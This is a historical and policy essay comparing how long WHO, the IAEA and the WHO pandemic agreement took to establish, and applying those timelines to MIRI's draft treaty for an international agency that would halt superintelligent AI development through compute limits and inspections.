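# How long past international organizations took to establish, and what that implies for short AI timelines

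## When an international body counts as established, and what an AI halt agency would do

Artificial superintelligence means AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet, but several AI companies are trying to. Some researchers and campaigners want governments to agree to stop them, at least until someone knows how to build such a system safely. Governments would not trust one another to comply, so several proposals for such an agreement include an international body to check that everyone is keeping it. Here, "AI halt agency" means any proposed international body that would monitor and enforce an agreed stop to the development of superintelligent AI.

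"Short timelines" refers to the view that AI able to escape human control, or to surpass humans at nearly everything, may arrive within a few years. If that view is right, governments may not be able to build an international agency soon enough for it to matter. They have founded hundreds of international organizations over the past two centuries, which provides plenty of evidence about how long the process takes, but the answer depends a good deal on which dates one picks for its start and end.

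### The stages of establishment

Suppose, as an invented example, that a virus escapes from a laboratory in 1980 and governments eventually respond by creating an agency to inspect such laboratories.

| Stage | What happens | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An event persuades governments that something is missing | 1980 |
| Proposal | A government or official body first formally proposes the institution that states later build | 1985 |
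| Start of negotiation | Delegates begin work on a text | 1991 |
| Adoption | Negotiators agree the final text | 1996 |
| Signature | Governments sign it | 1997 |
| Entry into force | The treaty becomes legally binding | 1998 |
| First operations | Inspectors visit their first laboratory | 2000 |

The interval is two years if measured from adoption to entry into force, and twenty if measured from the escape to the first inspection. Someone could therefore argue that treaties are quick, or that they are hopeless, by choosing different dates, without misstating anything. The trigger is the least certain date because historians can disagree about which event prompted a government to act.

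The middle stages have settled legal meanings, which the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* (1999) explains. Adoption fixes the form and content of the text. A conference normally adopts a treaty by a two-thirds vote of the states present, while an existing organization usually does so by resolution. States then sign the treaty. Where a treaty requires ratification, signing does not yet bind the state, but it does oblige the state to refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. Ratification is the state's formal consent to be bound. The time between signature and ratification allows a government to win approval at home, often from a legislature, and to pass whatever laws the treaty requires.

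The table gives no single year for ratification because each state ratifies on its own schedule. A treaty with many parties commonly enters into force once a set number of states have consented. Some treaties also require a waiting period or the consent of certain kinds of state. If a treaty has no rule for when it enters into force, the default is that every negotiating state must consent first.

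This process can take a long time even when the subject is dry. The convention that codifies these rules dates from 1969 but entered into force only on 27 January 1980. A companion convention of 1986, on treaties with international organizations, was still not in force when the guide came out thirteen years later.

Entry into force is also a poor measure of when an agency is established. A treaty can bind its parties while the agency still has no inspectors. A body can even start work before its treaty is in force, if states agree to apply the treaty provisionally.

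Political scientists who count international organizations also have to decide when each one began. Pevehouse and Nordstrom (2003), in *Codebook for Correlates of War 2 International Governmental Organizations Data Set*, which covers 495 organizations between 1816 and 2000, date each organization from the first year in which it functions. Their notes show how far apart the possible dates can be. States signed the treaties behind the International Tropical Timber Organization in 1985, but the organization did not exist until 1987. The Latin Union traces its founding to a 1954 treaty but has had a permanent secretariat only since 1983. Pevehouse and Nordstrom give 1954 as its year of formation but record no members before 1983. They date the Andean Common Market to 1970, while the Union of International Associations, which publishes a standard yearbook on such bodies, dates it to 1992.

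The historical cases below follow a similar rule. Each one reports every stage and ends at first operations, meaning the first time a body does its main job, such as inspecting a site or trying a case. The cases need to cover a wider range of bodies than the dataset does. Pevehouse and Nordstrom require three member states and a permanent secretariat, and they leave out anything that another international organization created. Those criteria would exclude a club of governments with no secretariat, a tribunal set up by the UN Security Council, and an AI agency whose only members were the United States and China.

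### Three routes

Governments can create such a body in roughly three ways. The UN-based route places it inside the UN system, either as a specialized agency or through a resolution of a UN organ such as the Security Council. On the treaty-based route, states write a separate treaty with its own members and conditions for entry into force. On the club-based route, a small group of governments coordinates through political commitments, which don't require ratification.

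The routes overlap, so a body's place in the UN system is not enough to determine whether it can avoid the wait for ratification. A Security Council resolution avoids that wait, but a new UN specialized agency needs its own founding treaty, which states must ratify or formally accept in some other way. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, is harder to classify. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes it as an autonomous organization within the UN system, yet it has its own statute, which a UN conference approved in 1956.

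A framework convention is a looser kind of treaty that sets broad obligations first and leaves the specifics to later protocols. It is one of the models that Scholefield and colleagues review for AI. Its entry into force may do little to bring about a halt, because the rules that inspectors would apply might not exist yet.

Some binding agreements also need no ratification. The United Nations includes memoranda of understanding and exchanges of notes among them, and observes that governments often choose an exchange of notes for its speed or to avoid a vote in the legislature. Two governments in a hurry could do the same for AI. But most two-country treaties that skip ratification deal with routine, less political matters, unlike an order to stop a very large industry's most advanced work.

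### What the agency would have to do

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe, has published fifteen draft articles, with a commentary on each, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Scher and colleagues offer the text as an illustration and accept that the political will for it does not exist.

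Under Article I, each party promises not to develop or deploy superintelligence and to prevent anyone on its territory from doing so. Since nobody can tell in advance which system would be superintelligent, the parties limit the computation used to train an AI, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps. They ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what it took to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Smaller runs need no permission. Existing models may stay in use, but nobody may give them more than 10²³ FLOP of further training.

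Such a rule can't be enforced unless somebody can see where the computation happens, and most of the agency's tasks follow from that. Every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s (an Nvidia chip; sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025) must be in a declared facility. The limit is 16 partly because of how long a cluster that size would take to reach the compute thresholds. Sixteen H100s running at a realistic efficiency perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At that rate they reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years, so a cluster too small to declare could reach the monitored band, but would take impractically long to reach the forbidden one.

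Inspectors check what the chips in the declared facilities are doing. They can use tamper-proof cameras, measure electrical power, and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results agree. If they cannot tell whether a use is permitted, the operator must switch the chips off. The agency also monitors chip factories, and a factory that it cannot monitor must stop making AI chips.

Hardware controls would weaken over time, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed falls by a factor of three each year. Their draft therefore also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. Agency staff would have to define which research is restricted, arrange interviews with researchers and protect whistleblowers. When someone reports a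 hidden site, the agency's council can order a challenge inspection, and the host country must open the site within 24 hours. Each country can face at most 20 such inspections a year.

An Executive Council, which initially includes only the United States and China, governs by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under the council, led by a Director-General, keeps the registers, updates the technical rules and coordinates inspections. The two countries' own inspectors and intelligence services, a large part of which already exists, do much of the checking.

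MIRI has also drafted a version that looks far more like a UN agency. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would create an International Superintelligence Agency. All parties would sit in its conference, and a technical secretariat would run the inspections. The permanent members of the UN Security Council would hold five of the fifteen seats on the agency's council, and the parties would share the costs on a scale derived from the UN's. A majority of the agency's council could order a challenge inspection, whereas in the two-member design either founder can block one, including one on its own soil.

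The smaller design should be quicker to set up, since it needs two governments' consent and borrows their staff. It is weakest where those governments distrust each other. Both designs would also have to start without an existing agency to build on, a handicap mentioned in the notes to the larger draft. The IAEA was more than ten years old when the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it new duties, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out that no comparable body exists for AI.

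By default, parties refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to states that don't join, and only parties may run large AI facilities. Article XII permits "Protective Actions" against any state, inside or outside the agreement, if there is credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence. Except in emergencies, parties must first try milder measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. After that they may sabotage the project by cyber operations, seize the chips or destroy the hardware by military force. Individual states would take these steps, and the Executive Council would review each one. The agency would have no forces of its own. A party that wants to leave must give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters before it goes.

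### The first day and after

The ban on large training runs has to apply at once, and governments could impose it on their own companies through domestic law. Somebody must also monitor the largest data centres from the start, to check that no forbidden run continues and to stop owners from moving chips out. In the schedule of Scher and colleagues, the deadline for monitoring depends on the size of the cluster. The last column below shows how long a cluster at the bottom of each size range would take to reach the forbidden 10²⁴ FLOP.

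| Deadline | Clusters under monitoring | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | More than 10,000 H100-equivalents | 1.2 days |
| Day 10 | More than 1,000 | 11.7 days |
| Day 100 | More than 100 | 117 days |
| Year 2 | More than 16 | 2 years |

The deadlines closely follow the last column, so a cluster at the bottom of its range would come under monitoring shortly before it could finish a forbidden run. Larger clusters in the same range would allow more time for cheating. One with 9,000 chips could finish a run in about 31 hours but might go unmonitored until Day 10. The schedule is also hard to reconcile with Article V of the same draft, which gives parties 120 days to find and consolidate every covered cluster, including the smallest.

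Other work can follow over months or years. The agency can refine its list of restricted research and test the models that developers train within the limits. Tamper-resistant monitoring devices inside the chips would reduce the need for on-site inspectors, but Scher and colleagues think good ones would take two to five years to develop.

Even the Day 1 tasks depend on much earlier preparation. By then, states should know where every cluster above 1,000 H100-equivalents is, and should have trained the inspectors and prepared secure buildings for chips that have to be moved. Some earlier treaties left this kind of work to a preparatory commission, a temporary body that hires staff and writes procedures before entry into force. The MIRI draft has no such commission and leaves the preparation to individual governments. It also leaves several technical annexes blank, including the precise definition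 of an AI chip, and none of its fifteen articles sets a condition for entry into force.

MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 sketches how governments might get that far. The United States and China would begin with a joint political commitment, for instance to keep AI out of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then open secure channels, disclose some of their AI work and notify each other before major training runs. Next, they would negotiate verifiable limits on training while jointly testing verification methods. Other countries would join the resulting agreement. This path starts on the club-based route and ends on the treaty-based one. MIRI does not estimate how long any part would take.

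## The World Health Organization, 1945 to 1948, and the pandemic agreement since 2021

The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, had about as easy a start as an international body can have. Governments broadly agreed that they wanted one, older bodies were already doing parts of the job, and the new agency would have little power over its members. Even so, it began work more than three years after it was proposed. Governments took more than half of that time to accept a text they had already signed.

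### From San Francisco to New York

The proposal for the WHO came out of the San Francisco conference of 25 April to 26 June 1945, which founded the UN, although health was not on the agenda. According to the Los Angeles Times (1998), Szeming Sze, a doctor with the Chinese delegation, recalled that the idea arose partly by accident, over lunch with a Norwegian and a Brazilian colleague. Brazil and China then submitted a declaration calling for a general conference "within the next few months" to establish an international health organization. The relevant committee approved it unanimously, according to the *Summary Report on Proceedings, Minutes and Final Acts* (1948), the official record of WHO's founding conference.

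By 1944, before the proposal, two health officials of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, were drafting a constitution for a "World Hygiene Organization" in Geneva, according to UN Today's *From 1946 to now WHO shows why health demands unity*.

The "next few months" became a year. Governments first asked the United States to host the conference, then decided that the UN's Economic and Social Council, which did not exist yet, should convene it. The council called the conference on 15 February 1946.

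The drafting then moved quickly. Sixteen public health experts, serving in a personal capacity, met in Paris on 18 March and finished a draft constitution by 5 April. France, the United Kingdom, the United States and Yugoslavia had each brought proposals. In a memoir quoted in *Origins of the WHO Definition of Health* (Burke, 2017), Sze recalled that the committee accepted "virtually the whole" of the American draft. All 51 UN members then sent delegations to New York, where five committees went through the draft in forty-two meetings. On 22 July the conference adopted the constitution and 61 states signed it, including ten that were not UN members.

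| Stage | Date | Months since previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal at San Francisco | April–June 1945 | – |
| UN council calls a conference | 15 February 1946 | 8–10 |
| Experts start drafting in Paris | 18 March 1946 | 1.1 |
| Conference opens in New York | 19 June 1946 | 3.0 |
| Adoption and signature | 22 July 1946 | 1.1 |
| Entry into force | 7 April 1948 | 20.5 |
| WHO starts work | 1 September 1948 | 4.8 |

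The whole process took 38 to 40 months, depending on which day of the San Francisco conference counts as the start. Writing and agreeing on the text took only four of those months.

### Waiting for 26 acceptances

Much of the long gap in the table is due to the clause setting how many states had to accept the constitution before it entered into force. The Paris experts had proposed 15, but several members of the Economic and Social Council wanted more. In New York, delegates argued for 21, for 26 and for two-thirds of the UN's members (34). They settled on an Egyptian compromise of 26, all of which had to be UN members.

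*The New World Health Organization* (Sharp, 1947) lists fourteen states that had accepted the constitution by 1 June 1947. Only ten belonged to the UN, and the other four (Albania, Italy, Switzerland and Transjordan) did not count towards the total. The constitution would have been one acceptance short on that date under the Paris proposal. It was sixteen short under the final rule and took another ten months to enter into force.

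To make joining easier, the drafters wrote "acceptance" in place of "ratification" so that governments could use less formal procedures, and they let a state join by signature alone. Only China and the United Kingdom joined that way on the day of signing. The rest signed subject to approval at home.

Even a government that supports a treaty can be slow to ratify it, as Australia was with WHO. Australia took an active part in the conference and won a seat on the body that ran WHO's affairs in the meantime. Yet the Australian Parliament's *World Health Organization* (1947), the Act that approved membership, became law only on 11 December 1947, nearly 17 months after Australia signed.

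### The Interim Commission

The experts in Paris had foreseen a gap and recommended a temporary body to fill it. The conference therefore created an Interim Commission of eighteen states. A committee first drafted a resolution to set it up, then worried that a resolution would be too weak a legal basis and turned it into a separate agreement. All 61 signatories of the constitution also signed this agreement. Of these, 47 signed it without reservation, while only two signed the constitution that way. Most of the governments that needed approval at home before joining a permanent organization could authorise a temporary one on the spot.

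The commission held its first meeting on 19 July 1946, three days before the signing ceremony. It had no contributions from members, so the UN agreed to lend it up to $1.3 million for its first two budget years, which WHO would repay. Its executive secretary, Brock Chisholm of Canada, could hire staff immediately and had instructions to consider people from the older health bodies. He later became WHO's first director-general, which gave the permanent organization some continuity of leadership.

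On paper, much of the commission's job was preparation. It had to convene the first World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of all members, and draft a programme and budget for it. It also had to negotiate the takeover of existing bodies. But it could take up any urgent health problem that a government brought to it, and it soon had services of its own to run:

- On 16 October 1946 it took over the League's work on reporting epidemics and on standardizing drugs and vaccines.
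- On 1 December 1946 it took over the epidemic services of the United Nations Relief and Rehabilitation Administration (UNRRA), which had provided aid to countries damaged by the war.
- Between January and April 1947 it took over UNRRA's health work in Europe and the Far East, and continued field services in fourteen countries.

These dates come from *The World Health Organization*, a chapter in the United Nations yearbook for 1947–48. The field services included malaria control in Greece, which UNRRA had begun and which cut cases by more than 80 per cent.

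Governments intended the commission to last a few months. It lasted just over two years because acceptances came in slowly, as the United Nations' *The World Health Organization (WHO)* explains in the following yearbook.

This makes it harder to say when WHO became a working institution. If the test is when a body first did its main job, there is a good case for 16 October 1946, when the commission began handling epidemic reports. That was 16 to 18 months after the proposal, less than half the time from the proposal to September 1948. WHO's own history of its first ten years also starts its staff figures in 1946. A temporary mandate saved nearly two years, partly because trained staff were already producing the reports. An AI halt agency would have no such service to inherit.

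### Cholera in Egypt

The commission's hardest test came in September 1947, when cholera broke out in Egypt. The country had been free of the disease since the outbreak of 1902, according to *Cholera Epidemic in Egypt (1947)* by Aly Tewfik Shousha, a senior official at the Egyptian health ministry. Shousha was well placed to ask for help because he had become a vice-chairman of the Interim Commission in 1946.

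The commission coordinated the search for vaccine, arranged to have it flown in and advised on preventive measures. Donor countries sent almost six million millilitres of vaccine. The Egyptian government reported that it had the epidemic under control within six weeks, which the United Nations called a record in medical history.

That praise should be discounted somewhat, because cholera had spread throughout the country before vaccine was available in quantity, and the airlift came too late to contain it to one region. The Spectator's *Organising World Health*, from February 1948, gives a toll of more than ten thousand deaths. It is hard to know how much worse the epidemic would have been without the commission. The episode does show that a body whose founding treaty was seven months from entering into force could organize an international emergency response, but it could do so because Egypt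 wanted the help. An interim body trying to inspect a data centre against the owner's wishes would need legal powers that the commission never had.

### Why the text came together so quickly

WHO's advantages did much more for the drafting than for the ratifications.

The first was a long history of cooperation. Governments had held international conferences on quarantine since 1851. By 1946 they had an Office International d'Hygiène Publique in Paris (founded by a 1907 agreement), a Pan American Sanitary Bureau, the League's Health Organization and UNRRA's health division. The U.S. Public Health Service's *The World Health Organization*, written soon after the conference, attributes the speed to careful groundwork and to this experience.

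Absorbing older bodies was also complicated. The agreement behind the Paris office renewed automatically every seven years, and the current period ran to 1949. Sixty states signed a protocol that let WHO or its Interim Commission take over the office's duties at once and left the office's legal dissolution for later. The Pan American bureau resisted absorption more. The conference discussed the bureau's status at length and settled for integration by "mutual consent". In January 1947 the bureau's members insisted that it keep its name, and the United Nations still described its integration as pending at the end of 1949.

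The war had also left an urgent need for disease control, and UNRRA's authority to administer the wartime quarantine conventions was due to expire in July 1946, the month the New York conference finished. The US Senate had called in December 1945 for a conference as soon as possible.

There was also little to disagree about. Before the conference, the U.S. Public Health Service counted only two major unresolved problems, which were whether the Soviet Union would come (it did) and what to do about the existing regional bodies. Some votes on details were close, but every final decision was unanimous. Sharp notes that when Ukraine proposed permanent seats on WHO's executive board for the five great powers, only one other delegation supported it. The five powers evidently did not think in 1946 that a health board was worth controlling. They hold permanent seats on the UN Security Council, and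 the larger of MIRI's two draft AI treaties reserves council seats for them.

Governments had good reason to be relaxed, because WHO could not make them do much. It could assist them "upon request", and give emergency aid upon their "request or acceptance". Its Assembly could adopt quarantine regulations, but WHO had no inspectors to check compliance. Members had to report on their health laws and statistics, but the Soviet Union had that duty narrowed to material that a state had already published. Congress approved American membership on the understanding that the *Constitution of the World Health Organization* (1946) did not commit the country to any specific legislation. An AI halt agency would require far more from governments, including access to data centres and the right to have chips switched off.

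The harmony ended in February 1949, less than six months after WHO started work, when the Soviet Union, Ukraine and Byelorussia announced that they no longer considered themselves members. By August 1950 eight countries had announced their withdrawal. Their chief complaint was that WHO had failed to spread medical technology, according to *Technology transfer, intellectual property, and the fight for the soul of WHO*. Poland, for instance, objected that WHO had not stood up to the United States over the sale of extractors, machines used in making penicillin. So governments had conflicting interests in health, but the 1946 constitution was broad enough that they could sign it without resolving those conflicts.

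### The pandemic agreement

WHO's most recent attempt at a treaty has gone more slowly, even though the organization, its staff and its annual Assembly already existed. In December 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, member states decided to negotiate a legally binding agreement on preventing and responding to pandemics. The Assembly adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, about 41 months later. WHO's founders took slightly less time to get from a lunch in San Francisco to a working organization.

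The World Health Assembly could adopt the agreement in 2025 only because negotiators left the hardest part, pathogen access and benefit-sharing, to a later annex. Under the planned system, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and in return get quick and fair access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them. A new working group was supposed to finish the annex in time for the May 2026 Assembly but did not.

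The talks were still going on in November 2026. According to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026), Brazil's ambassador reported considerable progress on access and benefits after two weeks of meetings in Geneva. In WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), member states confirmed that they now aim to put the annex before the Assembly in May 2027.

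States cannot sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts the delayed annex, so at the end of 2026 none has signed or ratified it. Even if the annex passes on schedule, the first possible signature will come about 65 months after the decision to negotiate, compared with 13 to 15 months from proposal to signature in the 1940s. The agreement will then need sixty ratifications to enter into force. If those take as long as the 26 did after 1946, which is optimistic, it will enter into force in early 2029, just over seven years after the decision to negotiate.

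David Manheim, a policy researcher who followed the negotiations closely and compares them with a possible AI treaty, blames the lack of a shared aim. He says governments agreed in 2021 that they urgently needed a treaty, but not on what it was for. Some wanted fair access to vaccines, while others wanted stronger supply chains, attention to animal health or money to deal with climate change. The resulting agreement combined everyone's proposals, contained no real commitments and left states in full control of their health systems.

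Some of the reporting from Geneva supports this. Nearly five years after the decision to negotiate, delegates were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential", whether to exclude influenza viruses for some purposes, and which laboratories and databases should take part. Ramakrishnan (2026) describes these talks in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, an account for the advocacy group Third World Network. Some delegations told Third World Network that they saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. But one of the people who shaped the original accord has warned against further delay, as Health Policy Watch reports in *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026).

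But the dispute over the annex looks more like bargaining over terms than confusion about aims. The purpose of the system is fairly clear, and governments on both sides would gain from it. They still have to settle how much a country can expect in return for its samples, and what the countries where vaccine makers are based must guarantee. Poland and its allies made a similar complaint about penicillin equipment in 1950. A clearer vision in 2021 might have produced a shorter and more coherent agreement, but governments would still have had to bargain over who gets the vaccines.

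The founding of WHO also fits poorly with Manheim's explanation. WHO's stated objective was the highest possible level of health for all peoples, and its constitution listed twenty-two functions, from eradicating epidemic diseases to improving housing and promoting mental health. Although the aim was very vague, delegates agreed on the text in under five weeks, probably because it did not require any of their governments to give up anything valuable.

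## The International Atomic Energy Agency, from the Baruch Plan to working inspections

On 19 June 1946, the day the WHO conference opened in New York, the Soviet Union answered an American plan for international control of nuclear energy with a rival plan. The health delegates finished in under five weeks, but the nuclear talks continued until the end of 1949 and ended without an agreement. Governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957 with a far more modest role, and it made its first inspection only in 1962.

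Although there are calls for an "IAEA for AI", an agency to halt AI development would have more in common with the failed Baruch Plan than with the IAEA, because it would have to stop the leading powers from doing something they were already doing.

### The plan that failed

In November 1945 the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada announced that they would share the science of peaceful nuclear energy once there were effective safeguards against its use in weapons. A month later the Soviet Union agreed to give the problem to a new UN Atomic Energy Commission, on condition that the commission answer to the Security Council, where the five great powers have vetoes. The General Assembly created the commission in its first resolution, in January 1946. David Fischer tells this story in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997). He helped negotiate the IAEA's statute and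 then worked for the agency for more than two decades, so he knew the people involved but was hardly neutral.

In March 1946 a US government committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal published a report on how international control might work. It concluded that inspection would not be enough while national governments ran their own nuclear industries. The same plants can make reactor fuel and bomb material, so a country could legally do much of the work of building a bomb while inspectors watched. The committee therefore wanted an international authority to own or run every activity that produced fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs. The authority would license and inspect all other nuclear activities. Once it was working effectively, the United States would stop making bombs and destroy those it had.

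Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented a version of this proposal to the UN commission on 14 June 1946 in a speech, *The Baruch Plan*. His main addition was that the authority would be able to punish violators, and no country could veto its decisions.

Andrei Gromyko gave the Soviet answer five days later. He proposed that governments first sign a convention outlawing nuclear weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months of its entry into force. The commission would turn to controls only after that.

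Each side had proposed an order of disarmament and inspection that left the other exposed. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and laboratories to a body that the West would probably lead, while the United States still had its bombs. The Americans offered to reduce their arsenal in stages, according to *The Manhattan Project*, but each reduction would come only after the matching stage of control was in place. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check that other countries were not building them.

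The veto was just as hard to settle. A government that gave up its veto would have to accept punishment whenever enough of the others voted for it, and the Soviet Union expected to be outvoted. When the commission voted on Baruch's proposal on 31 December 1946, the Soviet Union abstained, and by early 1947 the plan had failed.

In June 1947 the Soviet Union shifted its position slightly and proposed regular reporting and inspection of national nuclear programmes, including its own and America's. Fischer compares this system to the one that most of the world accepted two decades later. The United States and its allies rejected the Soviet proposal as inadequate, consistent with what Acheson and Lilienthal had said about inspection.

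Better drafting would probably not have saved the talks, because neither government was behaving as if it expected a deal. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945. He and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the negotiations closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable, according to the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents. In the summer of 1946, Congress passed a law that forbade sharing nuclear information, even for industrial use, until effective safeguards existed.

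The commission held some 200 sessions. By the time it gave up, the Soviet Union had tested a bomb, and the United Kingdom followed in 1952. American officials then concluded that it was too late to abolish nuclear weapons, because nobody could verify with enough confidence that the two main rivals weren't hiding weapons or fissile material. Delay could also make an AI halt harder to verify, since every year adds more chips for inspectors to trace.

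On paper, MIRI's draft agreement avoids the dispute over which step comes first by starting the ban and the monitoring of the largest data centres on the same day. Its two-member version also keeps the veto. These choices remove two of Moscow's 1946 objections but leave a third, that a country which thinks it is behind may prefer to catch up before it stops.

### From Eisenhower's speech to a working office

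President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in a speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953. The nuclear powers would contribute fissile material to an international bank, which would lend it out for peaceful uses. He hoped that the stocks available for weapons would gradually shrink until neither side could destroy the other in a surprise attack. He also argued that the plan had the advantage of letting governments begin without first agreeing on a worldwide system of inspection.

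The first Soviet reaction was dismissive. On 1 May 1954 the United States told Moscow that it would create the agency with or without the Soviet Union. In a note that day, it added that the proposal was not intended to control atomic weapons (quoted in Bechhoefer and Stein, *Atoms for Peace*, 1957), although Eisenhower had spoken of nuclear disarmament less than five months earlier.

| Stage | Date | Months since previous stage |
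|---|---|---|
| Eisenhower's speech | 8 December 1953 | – |
| First draft statute, from the United Kingdom | December 1954 | about 12 |
| Eight-nation draft goes to other governments | 22 August 1955 | about 8 |
| Twelve-nation draft | 18 April 1956 | 7.9 |
| Adoption | 23 October 1956 | 6.2 |
| Entry into force | 29 July 1957 | 9.2 |
| First General Conference opens | 1 October 1957 | 2.1 |
| First inspection | 1962 | 51–63 |

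The IAEA's statute entered into force about 44 months after Eisenhower's speech and just over eleven years after Baruch's. The proposal date used here is that of Eisenhower's speech, because Baruch proposed a different institution. But a government that wanted international control of nuclear energy in 1946 would have waited the full eleven years and then received much less than it asked for.

A small group did most of the drafting. The United States first negotiated with the United Kingdom, France, Canada, Australia, South Africa, Belgium and Portugal, several of which it included because they produced uranium. Bechhoefer (who had worked for the American negotiator) and Stein explain that the few states with nuclear material or large uranium resources would supply most of what the agency had to distribute. These states gave most of the power to a board on which they expected to sit. The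 other governments first saw a draft in August 1955.

By then the Soviet Union had changed its mind, and on 18 July 1955 it agreed to join the talks. Czechoslovakia, Brazil and India joined too, bringing the group to twelve. The twelve revised the statute in eighteen sessions over eight weeks, according to a US record in the National Security Archive (1956). Under their formula for the board, each of them could expect a seat at least every other year.

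Eighty-two states then attended the conference in New York. The twelve had written the rules of procedure, which required a two-thirds majority for any amendment and gave delegates only eight working days to propose one. About half of the amendments that came to a vote passed, but the final text stayed close to the draft. Seventy states signed it on 26 October 1956, the first day they could.

The IAEA took more than twice as long as WHO to get from proposal to adoption, but less than half as long to get from adoption to entry into force. Both treaties happened to have 26 qualifying ratifications when they entered into force. Governments may have ratified the IAEA statute faster partly because they had been reading drafts of it for more than a year before they adopted it, but the prospect of nuclear supplies and a seat on the first board was probably a bigger reason.

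A preparatory commission of eighteen states also began work on the day the statute opened for signature. Its staff, led by the Swiss diplomat Paul Jolles, drafted the first programme and budget and negotiated the agency's relationship with the UN. They often worked seven days a week, into the small hours. The commission had no existing services to run, unlike WHO's Interim Commission. Its work allowed the agency to hold its first General Conference nine weeks after the statute entered into force.

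### Why the second attempt succeeded

In *Negotiating the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1959), Bechhoefer wrote that the most significant feature of the negotiations was that they succeeded. The statute made agreement fairly easy because a state's only legal obligation on joining was to pay its share of the costs. A member had to accept inspection only if it received help through the agency or asked to be inspected, and it could still trade nuclear material without the agency's involvement.

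The nuclear powers gave up almost nothing. The United States pledged 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs, but mostly in uranium too dilute for weapons. The Soviet Union pledged 50 kilograms and the United Kingdom 20. During Eisenhower's presidency, the American arsenal grew from about 1,200 warheads to 18,700 and the Soviet one from 50 to 1,700. The Soviet Union also kept its power to veto any action against violators, because the agency would report violations to the Security Council.

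Other governments expected much in return for joining. In August 1955 some 1,500 delegates attended a UN conference in Geneva on peaceful nuclear energy, where France even published its method of extracting plutonium from used fuel. The chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission had already predicted electricity "too cheap to meter". Governments of poorer countries saw nuclear power as a quick way to prosperity, and the agency promised to help them acquire it.

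Inspection was still the most disputed part of the text, apart from the question of who should represent China. Several developing countries likened it to colonialism. India's delegate, Homi Bhabha, objected to a clause that would have let the board demand custody of a country's surplus plutonium, and won a compromise. But the disputed conditions were attached to aid, and a government that disliked them could decline the aid.

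Weaker demands explain only part of the difference. Stalin died in March 1953, and Fischer thinks an agreement of this kind would have been inconceivable in Stalin's last years. The Soviet Union also had its own bomb by then, and the United States was threatening to go ahead without it. Still, the change of leadership did not make either superpower willing to put its weapons programme under inspection, and they agreed only on the part that required little of them.

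They also won agreement by offering help with nuclear technology, an approach that would be very awkward for AI. The agency was supposed to spread the technology and keep it out of weapons, and spreading it made it harder to control. Molotov warned in 1954 that the plan would spread weapons material around the world. An American official later recalled telling his own Secretary of State that Molotov had been better informed on the point, and that Washington could only reply that "ways could be found" to prevent it. Fischer defends the policy on the grounds that the technology would have spread anyway, and that it was better to attach controls to it. That is reasonable for reactors, which have a peaceful use that governments wanted. An AI halt agency could offer its members help with existing, weaker AI, but it could not win them over by helping them build the systems it existed to prevent.

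The bank never opened, and the agency never needed a store or guards, because only minute quantities of the material that states offered reached Vienna. In *Looking back*, an article for the IAEA's thirtieth anniversary, Fischer identifies four main tasks that Eisenhower had in mind for the agency and says that by 1957 there was no prospect of any of them being carried out soon.

### The first inspections

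The agency uses "safeguards" to mean the inspections, records and measurements that show whether nuclear material has gone into weapons. Its powers to apply them grew in steps.

| Date | What the agency could do | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Train scientists and arrange nuclear supplies | Inspect anything, since it had neither rules nor inspectors |
| 1961–62 | Inspect small reactors that a government had placed under safeguards | Inspect large reactors, or enter most of Western Europe and the Soviet bloc |
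| 1968 | Inspect reactors of any size, and plants that make or reprocess fuel | See a country's whole nuclear programme, with very few exceptions |
| 1971–77 | Check all declared nuclear material in a growing number of countries | Search routinely for undeclared material, or inspect the weapons programmes of the five nuclear powers |
| 1991 | Go anywhere in Iraq without notice and destroy equipment | Do the same in any other country |
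| 1997 | Offer states a protocol with wider reporting and access | Make a state accept it, or stop a violator by force |

The agency took more than four years to get from the first row to the second, mainly because its members disagreed about whether it should inspect at all. In June 1958 India, backed by the Soviet Union and others, proposed that the agency not set up a safeguards division for the time being. The board rejected the proposal by 17 votes to 6, but held 25 meetings on whether to recruit the division's first staff.

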